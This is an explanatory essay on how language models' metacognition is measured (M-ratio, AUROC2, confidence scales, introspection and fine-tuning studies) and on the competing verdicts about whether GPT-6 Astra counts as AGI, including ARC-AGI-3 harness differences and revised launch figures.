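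Servajean and Servajean asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 20,000 sentences on the first task and 10,000 on each of the others, and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence was informative but fell short of the ideal.

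When the models did the same task, AUROC2 ranked them in mostly the same order as the M-ratio. Across tasks, AUROC2 largely followed d′. In one comparison, Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC2 on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task.

The same researchers also tested control, by warning the models that one of the two answers would have very serious consequences if wrong. In most cases the models gave that answer less readily. Switching some answers at random could also produce this effect, but it would lower d′. In 23 of 27 comparisons d′ showed no clear change, which suggests that the models mainly changed their answers on doubtful sentences. GPT-5 made the most consistent adjustments, but it also accounted for three of the four exceptions.

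### When there is no choice between two answers

The M-ratio depends on a choice between two answers, which open questions such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" don't offer. Cacioli first tried to work around this by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio stays close to 1 however good or bad the model's self-knowledge is. Cacioli withdrew the M-ratio results for this reason and replaced them with a different measure:

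Metacognitive information = information that confidence gives about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness

On this scale, the invented Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 1. Cacioli asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 8,000 factual questions at seven settings for the randomness of their output, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli calculated the models' confidence from the average log probability of the tokens in each answer, rather than having the models state it.

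Google's Gemma-2 was the most accurate of the four models on the main set of questions, at 62.7%, but had the least informative confidence, at 0.151. The basic version of Meta's Llama-3 was the least accurate, at 47.8%, but had the most informative confidence, at 0.300. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Llama's accuracy by 26.2 percentage points, to 74.0%, and Gemma's by 17.4 points, to 80.1%.

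An earlier version of the paper reported that confidence was always less informative in more accurate models. Cacioli withdrew that claim too, after finding that the automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, often because the right name was inside a longer sentence. After the correction, Mistral's model fell from first to third for metacognitive information. Marking errors distort any measure of self-knowledge, because a model that is rightly confident looks overconfident when its correct answer is marked wrong. Some errors remain, so the ranking could change again.

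### The effect of the confidence scale

A model's stated confidence depends on the range of numbers it may use. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six main models on general knowledge, grade-school maths and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most frequent numbers made up at least 78% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those.

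Changing the confidence scale changed the M-ratio even when the questions stayed the same. For GPT-5.2, it was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 20, 0.92 from 0 to 100, 0.84 from 0 to 5, and 0.69 from 60 to 100. All six models did better on the scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale.

These figures are more useful for comparing scales than for measuring self-knowledge. Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence and correctness, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply. Part of the drop on the 60-to-100 scale may also come from the calculation. Dai and Wang convert every scale to a range from 0 to 1 and count ratings above a fixed point, such as 0.9, as high confidence. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the usual scale and counts as high, but it becomes 0.875 on the 60-to-100 scale and does not. GPT-5.2's most common rating on the usual scale was 95, so if it kept giving 95 on the 60-to-100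 scale, those answers would no longer count as high confidence.

### Sensitivity in medical reasoning

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) asked language models whether a patient's decline looked more like Alzheimer's disease or the effects of depression. Nazzal wrote 45 artificial cases that varied in the strength of the evidence and in whether some of it was missing or contradictory. Each case appeared in three wordings, making 135 trials, of which 108 had a correct answer.

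OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano was right on 93.5% of those trials, but its M-ratio was only 0.31 (meta-d′ of 1.07 divided by d′ of 3.46). A model that separates the two diagnoses so well should be much better at detecting its own mistakes. The model's AUROC2 of 0.876, taken alone, looks like good self-knowledge. Nazzal treats the M-ratio as exploratory, and both the M-ratio and the AUROC2 depend on only seven errors, five of them from different wordings of the same three cases.

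Those three cases pointed moderately towards Alzheimer's disease but also contained signs of depression. The model was right in 44% of these trials, though its average confidence was 73%. Missing information generally lowered its confidence, but contradictory information did not. Overall it was slightly underconfident, so a doctor could not have used its average calibration to identify the cases in which it was most likely to mislead.

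In Nazzal's results, GPT-5.5 got all 108 trials right. This left no wrong answers to compare with the right ones, so its AUROC2 is undefined. An evaluator who required a minimum AUROC2 couldn't pass the model, however sensible its confidence was.

### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

Even a high AUROC2 may not show that a model has any self-knowledge. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both get 40 easy ones right and 20 very hard ones wrong. Each also gets half of the remaining 40 right, but they succeed on different halves. Both state 90% confidence on the easy questions, 10% on the very hard ones and 50% on the rest. Neither model's ratings distinguish which of the remaining 40 questions it can answer, yet each model's AUROC2 is 0.92 and would stay the same if they swapped ratings.

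Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models for individuated metacognition, which they define as a model's ability to assess its own chances on a particular question, without attempting it, beyond what any model could tell from the question. They used six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could answer each question. Then they compared pairs of models to see whether the one that said yes did better than the one that said no.

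The relationship was very weak, averaging 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even this small effect disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy. The models seemed to judge the same questions to be hard and to differ mainly in how readily they answered yes.

A simpler set of mathematics problems looked like an exception, with an average of 0.072 that remained for models of similar accuracy. The effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before reporting the result. Moran and Whiting exclude this because they want to measure what models know about their abilities without attempting the problem. Someone interested in useful behaviour might count it,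 since people also find out whether they can solve a problem by trying.

In another test, Moran and Whiting took one model per benchmark (two for general knowledge) and asked it about each question 20 times. In six of seven comparisons, the average opinion of all the models predicted the chosen model's success better than that model's own answers did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC2 was 0.75 with the group's opinion and 0.62 with its own. A user who wanted to predict a model's success would therefore often do better to ask the other models. However, averages over many models contain less random error, so the result doesn't prove that a model has no private knowledge of its abilities.

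These findings are compatible with the M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90. Servajean and Servajean asked models about answers they had just given, and a model can rate such an answer sensibly by noticing that the sentence is ambiguous. Moran and Whiting asked for a forecast and tested whether it was specific to the model. Their main study also collected only one yes or no per question, which could hide weak differences in confidence.

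### Introspection and training

If a model's confidence can reflect the difficulty of the question, evidence of introspection has to come from something that isn't visible in the text. In concept-injection experiments, such as Lindsey's in 2025, researchers add a pattern of activity associated with an idea to the network while it runs, and ask the model whether it notices anything. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can detect injected concepts in some settings, but the ability is fragile. They also describe models that learned from examples to report, and sometimes control, some of their internal activity, though only a small part of it was accessible in this way.

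A model's ability to notice an artificial disturbance is better evidence of access to internal states than a confidence rating is. But this ability is very different from knowing whether it can answer a question about chemistry, and a model could have either one without the other.

Developers can also train models to be better judges of their own knowledge. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put each factual question to a model and asked separately whether it knew the answer. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters. A copy earned one point for answering correctly and another if it had accurately said whether it knew the answer. They then shifted the original model's parameters towards those of the best copies and repeated the process.

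A version of d′ measures the effect by comparing how often a model claims to know the answer when it is right and when it is wrong. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, this score rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The model's accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, so the training changed more than its self-knowledge. But the method also improved judgements about invented facts that a model had learned beforehand, even though the training questions were about real facts. Other models could not have known the invented facts, so a sense of difficulty shared between models is a less likely explanation for that improvement.

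Of three commercial models given the same test, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest simple score but the lowest d′. Its claims about whether it knew the answer matched its results on 90.7% of questions, compared with 84.7% for GPT-5.2 and 81.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, it answered 92.7% of questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by always claiming to know the answer. It made that claim on 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.68, compared with about 0.95 for the other two models.

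### No agreed pass mark

None of these measures has a generally accepted threshold. Park and colleagues offer rough bands, in which a d′ of about 0.5 is low and 1.0 is moderate, and an AUROC2 above 0.7 is moderate to high. Under the AUROC2 band, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 has poor metacognition, even though it uses its information perfectly. An M-ratio of 1 has a clearer meaning, but every model that Servajean and Servajean tested would fail if the pass mark were 1 and pass if it were 0.6.

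The table applies some possible cut-offs to the results above. Only the cut-offs of 0.7 and 1.0 come from Park and colleagues' bands.

| Model | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invented Model A | Calibration error below 0.05 (0) | AUROC2 above 0.7 (0.5) |
| Invented Model B | AUROC2 above 0.7 (1) | Calibration error below 0.05 (0.18) |
| gpt-4.1-nano, diagnosis | AUROC2 above 0.7 (0.876) | M-ratio above 0.6 (0.31) |
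| Gemini 3 Flash, general knowledge | Claims match results on 90% of questions (90.7%) | d′ for claims of at least 1.0 (0.68) |
| GPT-5.2, three benchmarks | M-ratio above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 20 (0.95) | M-ratio above 0.9 on a scale from 60 to 100 (0.69) |

Human performance could serve as a standard, but only if evaluators gave people and models the same questions and the same confidence scale. Existing comparisons give mixed results. According to Liu and colleagues, some commercial models were better than people at telling their own right predictions from their wrong ones on tasks such as forecasting American football games, though often in tests with fewer than 50 examples. The models were worse than people at adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done.

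### Whether general intelligence requires metacognition

The best argument for the requirement is that a system without metacognition can't recover from its own mistakes, and mistakes accumulate in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error only 36% of the time. If it notices four out of five of its mistakes and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success, it completes the task 79% of the time. The benefit should be larger on unfamiliar problems, because mistakes are more common and nobody has prepared the system for them.

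Opponents of a metacognition criterion can use the same calculation. A system that couldn't notice its mistakes but got each step right 98.8% of the time would also finish about 79% of the tasks. Another program could check for mistakes, as software tests do for a model's code. If two systems do equally well across the full range of human tasks, it seems arbitrary to call only one of them generally intelligent because the other can't report how confident it is. We still consider an overconfident surgeon generally intelligent, even though she may endanger patients.

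Supporters can reply that the surgeon still has a good deal of metacognition, since she rereads a confusing scan and knows that she can't speak Finnish. The comparison with a more skilled system also assumes that someone has already raised its accuracy to 98.8%, which is hard to do for problems nobody has foreseen. An outside checker helps only if it can recognize a right answer. The disagreement depends on whether general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar problems without help. If it does, general intelligence is very hard to achieve without some ability to notice and correct one's own errors.

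This argument supports requiring a system to monitor and control its reasoning, but not requiring introspection or accurate confidence percentages. A system that stopped, checked and changed its approach at the right moments would meet the practical need even if it always stated 95% confidence. The most relevant test would be whether it recovers from errors on new tasks, which none of the confidence measures test.

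A good score on these measures is not evidence of generality either. After training, the small Qwen model had a higher d′ for its claims than any of the three commercial models, meaning it was better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. But it answered only half of the questions correctly and knew much less than the commercial models did.

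## GPT-6 Astra judged by several thresholds

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test supplied the most widely quoted result, had access to much the same evidence as Brockman and Huang but declined to call the model an AGI.

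### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The result came from ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions on which no leading model reached 1% when the games came out in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra on games withheld from the public, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores came from the same model, but the harness, the software around it, differed in what it let the model keep from one request to the next.

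The Standard harness gives the model everything it needs to solve each game, but the model has to select what to record because only its notes carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

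| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

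Reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's score with the Standard harness but barely affected it with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Each headline figure is the best result from six settings. The averages are about 45% with the Standard harness and 98% with the adapter, so reporting the best result raises the Standard figure much more than the adapter figure.

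The Standard score compares Astra with other models under the same minimal conditions. Astra's 62.7% is still far above the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, without its developer's memory features.

The adapter score instead measures how well Astra performs with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to how a customer would use the model. It is also arguably fairer. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a test that removes a model's earlier reasoning gives the model a handicap they don't have.

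One objection to the adapter is that it may credit Astra with its engineers' intelligence. The foundation had kept special harnesses out of its official ranking for that reason, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained in March. The objection is weaker here because OpenAI says that its settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, and The Next Web notes that any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's API. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, which can also be true, because rivals can use the features with OpenAI's models but can't add them to their own. Results obtained with the adapter are therefore a poor basis for ranking developers, but they are reasonable evidence that Astra can learn the games.

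OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, blurred the two questions by placing Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a footnote about the different settings. The Next Web repeated the comparison with Sol but later explained that the figures came from different harnesses. A suitable harness can greatly improve other models' results too. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using one that Nvidia built.

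### Whether Astra learned as efficiently as people

The number of actions Astra took indicates how much trial and error it needed. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

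The baseline was the median of the successful players in a pool of about 500 members of the public. In March, The Decoder described a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. Astra would probably have beaten the stricter baseline on fewer levels.

Efficiency also depends on what the evaluator counts. If the runs covered the 55 withheld games the foundation uses for commercial models, Astra cost about $475 per game with the Standard harness at maximum effort and about $340 with the adapter at high effort. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra used actions more efficiently than people but cost far more per game. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but that definition alone doesn't specify which kind of efficiency matters.

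### The other launch results

OpenAI reported gains in many other areas. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, compared with 83.0% for Sol and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. On AutomationBench, which covers business tasks that take several steps in different applications, it scored 41.4%, more than twice Sol's 18.1%. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

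Astra did not lead on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's tables give scores for other models but not for humans on the same tasks, so they are not enough on their own to determine whether Astra is at human level.

The most important omission from the launch tables was a result on GDPval, the closest OpenAI has come to a test of its Charter definition of AGI.

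Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, has its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA v2. Live Science reports that Astra scored well below Sol on it, and The Next Web mentions a drop of roughly 80 Elo points on an economically weighted test, apparently the same one. On the usual scale of Elo, a rating system from chess, a model rated 80 points lower wins about 39% of direct comparisons. These results compare two models, so they can't show whether either outperforms professionals, but they don't support the idea that Astra was the first model to meet the Charter definition.

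OpenAI also changed some of its figures after publication. According to The Next Web, Fortune journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered results. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's reported FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's reported score on a recent version of ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and two Anthropic models' reported scores on a health test also rose.

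Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, called this "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. That variation could explain the change in the hallucination rate if the test was small, but Reuel and Hardy could not find the test's size in OpenAI's documentation. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 4.2% would run from about 0.3% to 8.1%, which includes 2%. With 10,000 questions, it would run from about 3.8% to 4.6%.

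A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch also gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, not 99.9%. The difference may come from the effort setting. In ARC Prize's results, the adapter score is 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort.

### Brockman, Huang and Epoch AI

Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes.

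Brockman came closer to stating a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the real question is whether a system behaves as people would expect a real AI to behave, by learning from its users and adapting to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the memory for this is stored in the model's parameters or in a file of notes. An evaluator could test this, for example by checking whether a system needs fewer corrections from the same user after three months. But Brockman gave no test or pass mark, and none of the tables in the launch announcement reports results for this kind of learning.

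In the same interview, he said that computer use had "crossed the threshold for me". Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and Sol had already scored 65.7%. If his threshold is a score on that test, it must lie between the two. He may instead have meant speed, since Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75.

Bauschard reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history and compares Astra to the first smartphone, which began an era although it lacked many features of today's phones. This reading is sympathetic, but it makes the claim very hard to check, because Brockman would be predicting how people will look back on 2026, and no score from 2026 could prove him wrong.

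Huang gave even less support for his declaration. His post on 6 September offered no definition, and its main detail was that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Fortune (2026) reports that he had put the number at 300,000 in an earlier post, which he deleted. The number of chips reflects the scale of the training but doesn't show what the model can do. As the AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out, Astra's use of Nvidia chips also gives Huang an obvious commercial interest in the verdict.

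Huang had used a definition of AGI in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. According to Fortune, he answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that the company would not have to keep that value. In September he did not repeat this test or claim that Astra had passed it. According to TechSpot, he had dismissed the AGI milestone as senseless on an August earnings call.

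OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." The quotation heads a passage on scientific discovery and doesn't mention AGI, so it is not a verdict from Epoch AI on whether Astra has general intelligence.

### ARC Prize and Chollet

ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It explained that it had warned when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that evidence for AGI was still lacking.

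Critics can fairly ask what the test was for. In March, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed the promise in its title to the foundation. In the same report, Chollet made the weaker claim that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The best Standard score then rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, and in September the foundation credited Astra with meaningful progress. That verdict is consistent with Chollet's statement, though it disappoints anyone who expected a score of 100% to signal the arrival of AGI.

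Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, in effect applied Chollet's general condition for AGI, which is met when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction is easy to test, but he did not name a task that Astra had failed.

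### Marcus and the ten criteria

Marcus replied to Huang on the day of the post, objecting that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus's own standard was a list of ten criteria that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet between them. According to the Spanish-language site Diario TI, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten.

By that estimate, Astra would fail under almost any pass mark, whether all ten tasks, eight or a simple majority. The verdict therefore depends mainly on which tasks are on the list and how demanding they are. The estimate is also Marcus's own and does not come from a trial in which independent judges marked Astra's work on the tasks.

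Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten items describe something closer to superintelligence, or ability far beyond that of people. It adds that Marcus had helped develop another definition, the one used for the AGI score, which covers ten human abilities. Under that definition, a grader would have to test Astra on each ability, including long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result would count for only a small part of the total.

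### Forrester's "competent AGI"

Forrester, a research and advisory company, did declare that AGI had arrived, and it used criteria that it had published in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that acts autonomously towards goals in different domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It expects AGI to come in four stages, which it calls competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent, and it places Astra in the first. (This "competent" has nothing to do with the Competent level in Google DeepMind's scheme.)

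It judges the three abilities separately:

- **Tool-building:** Astra passes, because it wrote its own code libraries during the games without anyone asking for them.
- **Self-learning:** Astra barely passes, because it refined its actions during a game but lost what it had learned when the run ended.
- **Collaboration:** This is the weakest of the three. The first stage requires only that a system clarify goals in conversation, which Forrester thinks current models do unreliably.

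Forrester published its criteria a year in advance, so nobody can accuse it of fitting them to Astra. Its application of them is less convincing. Forrester mentions the code libraries together with the 62.7% score, but ARC Prize observed the libraries in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which gave Astra a place to run code. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The first stage also includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and Forrester cites no evidence that Astra can do this.

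A more basic problem is that the first stage requires less than the definition does. A system can qualify as competent AGI if it works effectively in one domain under close supervision, while the definition requires autonomous action across domains. Someone could therefore accept the definition and all of Forrester's findings and still conclude that AGI had not arrived. Forrester also suggests that Claude Fable in the right harness deserves the same label as Astra.

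### The AGI Society, Artificial Analysis and later reassessments

The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support a claim that Astra is AGI. According to Diario TI, the Society's review separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable tests. This avoids crediting Astra with another model's results or treating an untested ability as a missing one. The conclusion leaves open whether further tests would show that Astra qualifies.

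Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. If she is right, more tests will not help until people agree on what the tests should measure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said something similar when he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

People have used Artificial Analysis's results as evidence against the claim that Astra is AGI, though the company did not judge that claim itself. On the version of its Intelligence Index in use at the launch, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day, the company replaced that version with one that had harder tasks and more private tests. Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, but its scores also fell on tests of customer support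 for a bank, scientific programming in Python and reasoning about long texts.

This kind of index ranks models against one another. A flat score is a good reason to doubt that Astra is much better than Sol overall, but it can't show whether either model is above or below human level. If Sol were already an AGI, Astra could be one too with the same score.

Live Science returned to the question in October, after safety concerns led OpenAI to cancel the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It reports warnings that Astra's record scores reflect heavy prompt optimisation. That probably doesn't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result, because the published difference between the harnesses is in how they manage memory. The flat index and the poor result on workplace tasks, which Live Science also cites, are stronger evidence because they are relevant to how widely Astra improved.

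### The verdicts compared

| Source | Verdict on Astra | Stated criterion | Stated threshold | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Probably AGI | Learns from users and adapts to them | None | Computer use and personal judgement |
| Huang | AGI | None in September | None | Chips used in training |
| Epoch AI (Burnham) | A new era, with no verdict on AGI | None | None | None in the quotation |
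| ARC Prize | Not claimed to be AGI | Can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person | None; full marks on ARC-AGI-3 are not enough | Both ARC-AGI-3 scores |
| Walsh | Sceptical | Matches all human cognitive abilities | No trivial task that a child can do and Astra can't | A prediction |
| Marcus | Not AGI | The ten items drawn up with Brundage | Each item is pass or fail | His estimate of one or two passes |
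| Forrester | "Competent AGI", the first of four stages | Self-learning, collaboration and tool-building | Written descriptions without scores | ARC-AGI-3 runs in several harnesses |
| AGI Society | Not shown to be AGI | Direct evidence of general ability | None in numbers | A review of published results |
| Johnson | Not shown to be AGI | A stable definition has to come first | None | The lack of such a definition |
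| Artificial Analysis | No verdict on AGI | Average performance on a set of tests | None; it ranks models | An index score of 61 |

Very few of these disagreements are about facts. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's published table lists 62.7%, and OpenAI's hallucination rate changed twice in a short time. Correcting these figures would not change anyone's verdict on AGI.

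The dispute over Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% scores is about test conditions. It affects whether Astra can be said to have solved ARC-AGI-3 and how far it is ahead of its rivals. But it doesn't explain the disagreement over whether Astra is AGI, because ARC Prize published the 99.9% score and still didn't call Astra AGI, while Forrester cited both scores and did.

Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of general intelligence. Brockman's test is whether a system learns from its users, ARC Prize's is whether it can acquire any human skill, and the Charter's is whether it outperforms people at most paid work. Astra could meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two. Marcus's dispute with Huang is also about definitions, since Marcus's main complaint was that Huang had none.

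Forrester and ARC Prize reach different verdicts, but both accept that Astra learned unfamiliar games within a session, and both see limits to what that proves. They disagree largely about the threshold, because Forrester accepts learning that lasts for one session as enough for its first stage. Forrester's dispute with Marcus is also partly about the threshold, since it thinks his items are too demanding. The AGI Society disagrees with Forrester about a different threshold, how much evidence a system needs before anyone applies the label.

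## How different thresholds produce the same verdict or opposite ones

Evaluators can reach the same verdict about a system while using different thresholds. Those who disagree usually notice the difference, but those who agree have less reason to check, and readers may wrongly assume that the evaluators share a standard.

Suppose a developer tests a system in four domains. It scores 90, 85 and 80 in three familiar ones and 20 in the fourth, which is unfamiliar. Four evaluators look at the scores, and each has a different rule for calling the system generally intelligent:

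- A requires a mean of at least 65.
- B requires at least 50 in every domain.
- C requires at least 75 in more than half of the domains.
- D requires at least 50 in the unfamiliar domain.

A and C grant the label, because the mean is 68.75 and three scores out of four are above 75. B and D refuse it because of the 20. The developer then raises the score in the unfamiliar domain to 55, and all four evaluators grant the label, though none of them has changed a rule. If an update now lowers the first score from 90 to 45, they split again, but differently. A still grants the label because the mean is 66.25, and D grants it because the score in the unfamiliar domain is still 55. B refuses because of the 45, and C because only two scores out of four reach 75.

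| Scores (unfamiliar domain last) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 85, 80, 20 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 90, 85, 80, 55 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 45, 85, 80, 55 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 10, 76, 76, 76 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

With the extra system in the last row, the evaluators have split into two pairs in every possible way. Any two of them can agree with each other and disagree with the other two if the system has the right scores. The only connection that holds for all scores is that B can't grant the label unless D does, because the unfamiliar domain is one of the four that B checks.

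### Why several frameworks withheld the label in 2025

The models of 2025 fell short of AGI by several well-known standards, but that doesn't show that experts agreed on what was missing.

| Standard | Result in 2025 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels | Emerging, not Competent | The performance of a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks |
| AGI score | 57% for GPT-5, with 100% required | Full marks in most abilities, and any lasting memory |
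| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% for the competition winner | The ability to infer most of the unfamiliar rules |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not reached, in Todd's judgement | Work that employers would prefer to a person's in almost any job |

If a developer had given GPT-5 perfect long-term memory, its AGI score would have risen ten points to 67%, still far from 100%. Its results on ARC-AGI-2 would probably have changed little, because each puzzle contains everything the solver needs. Employers might have noticed a much larger difference, since many jobs depend on remembering what happened last month. The same improvement could therefore have resolved one evaluator's main objection without affecting another's.

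The number of negative verdicts depends on who applies the standard. Todd takes "most economically valuable work" to mean almost any job, which is stricter than the Charter's wording. Aguilera Briones considers the economic verdict indeterminate.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, use the phrase "illusion of consensus" for the false impression of agreement that a shared term can create. They also list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of inputs, success on unseen data and performance that surprises people. Two evaluators who both say a model is not general may therefore mean different things.

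The agreement in 2025 was still useful to someone who couldn't choose between the four standards, because the models failed the three that gave a clear result and had not clearly met the fourth. But it covered only those four. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already called the leading models AGIs in 2023, mainly because of their breadth, so if their standard had been included, the standards would not all have agreed.

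### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between evaluators is good evidence when they measured the same construct, used tests with independent errors, and fixed their cut-offs before they saw the results. Suppose a system with good reasoning passes any one of three reasoning tests 80% of the time, and a system without it passes 20% of the time. If an evaluator starts with even odds, one pass raises the odds of good reasoning to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the tests are independent, three passes raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if all three tests contain the same leaked questions, so that any system that passes one passes them all, the probability stays at 80%.

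The multiplication works only when all the tests address the same hypothesis. If one test measures memory, another measures reasoning about new puzzles and a third measures the ability to do paid work, three passes provide one piece of evidence for each ability. An evaluator can report all three but can't treat them as repeated confirmation of one hypothesis.

Disagreement is also more informative when the construct is the same. If two tests of reasoning give opposite results, at least one of them is unreliable or measures something else, and researchers can try to find out which. A and B use different constructs, so their disagreement about the invented system involves no error.

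Standards can be less independent than they look. Todd describes the AGI score as building on DeepMind's levels, and Gary Marcus helped write both the definition behind that score and the ten-task list he used to judge GPT-6 Astra. The verdicts can still be right, but someone who helps write two standards may overlook the same things in both.

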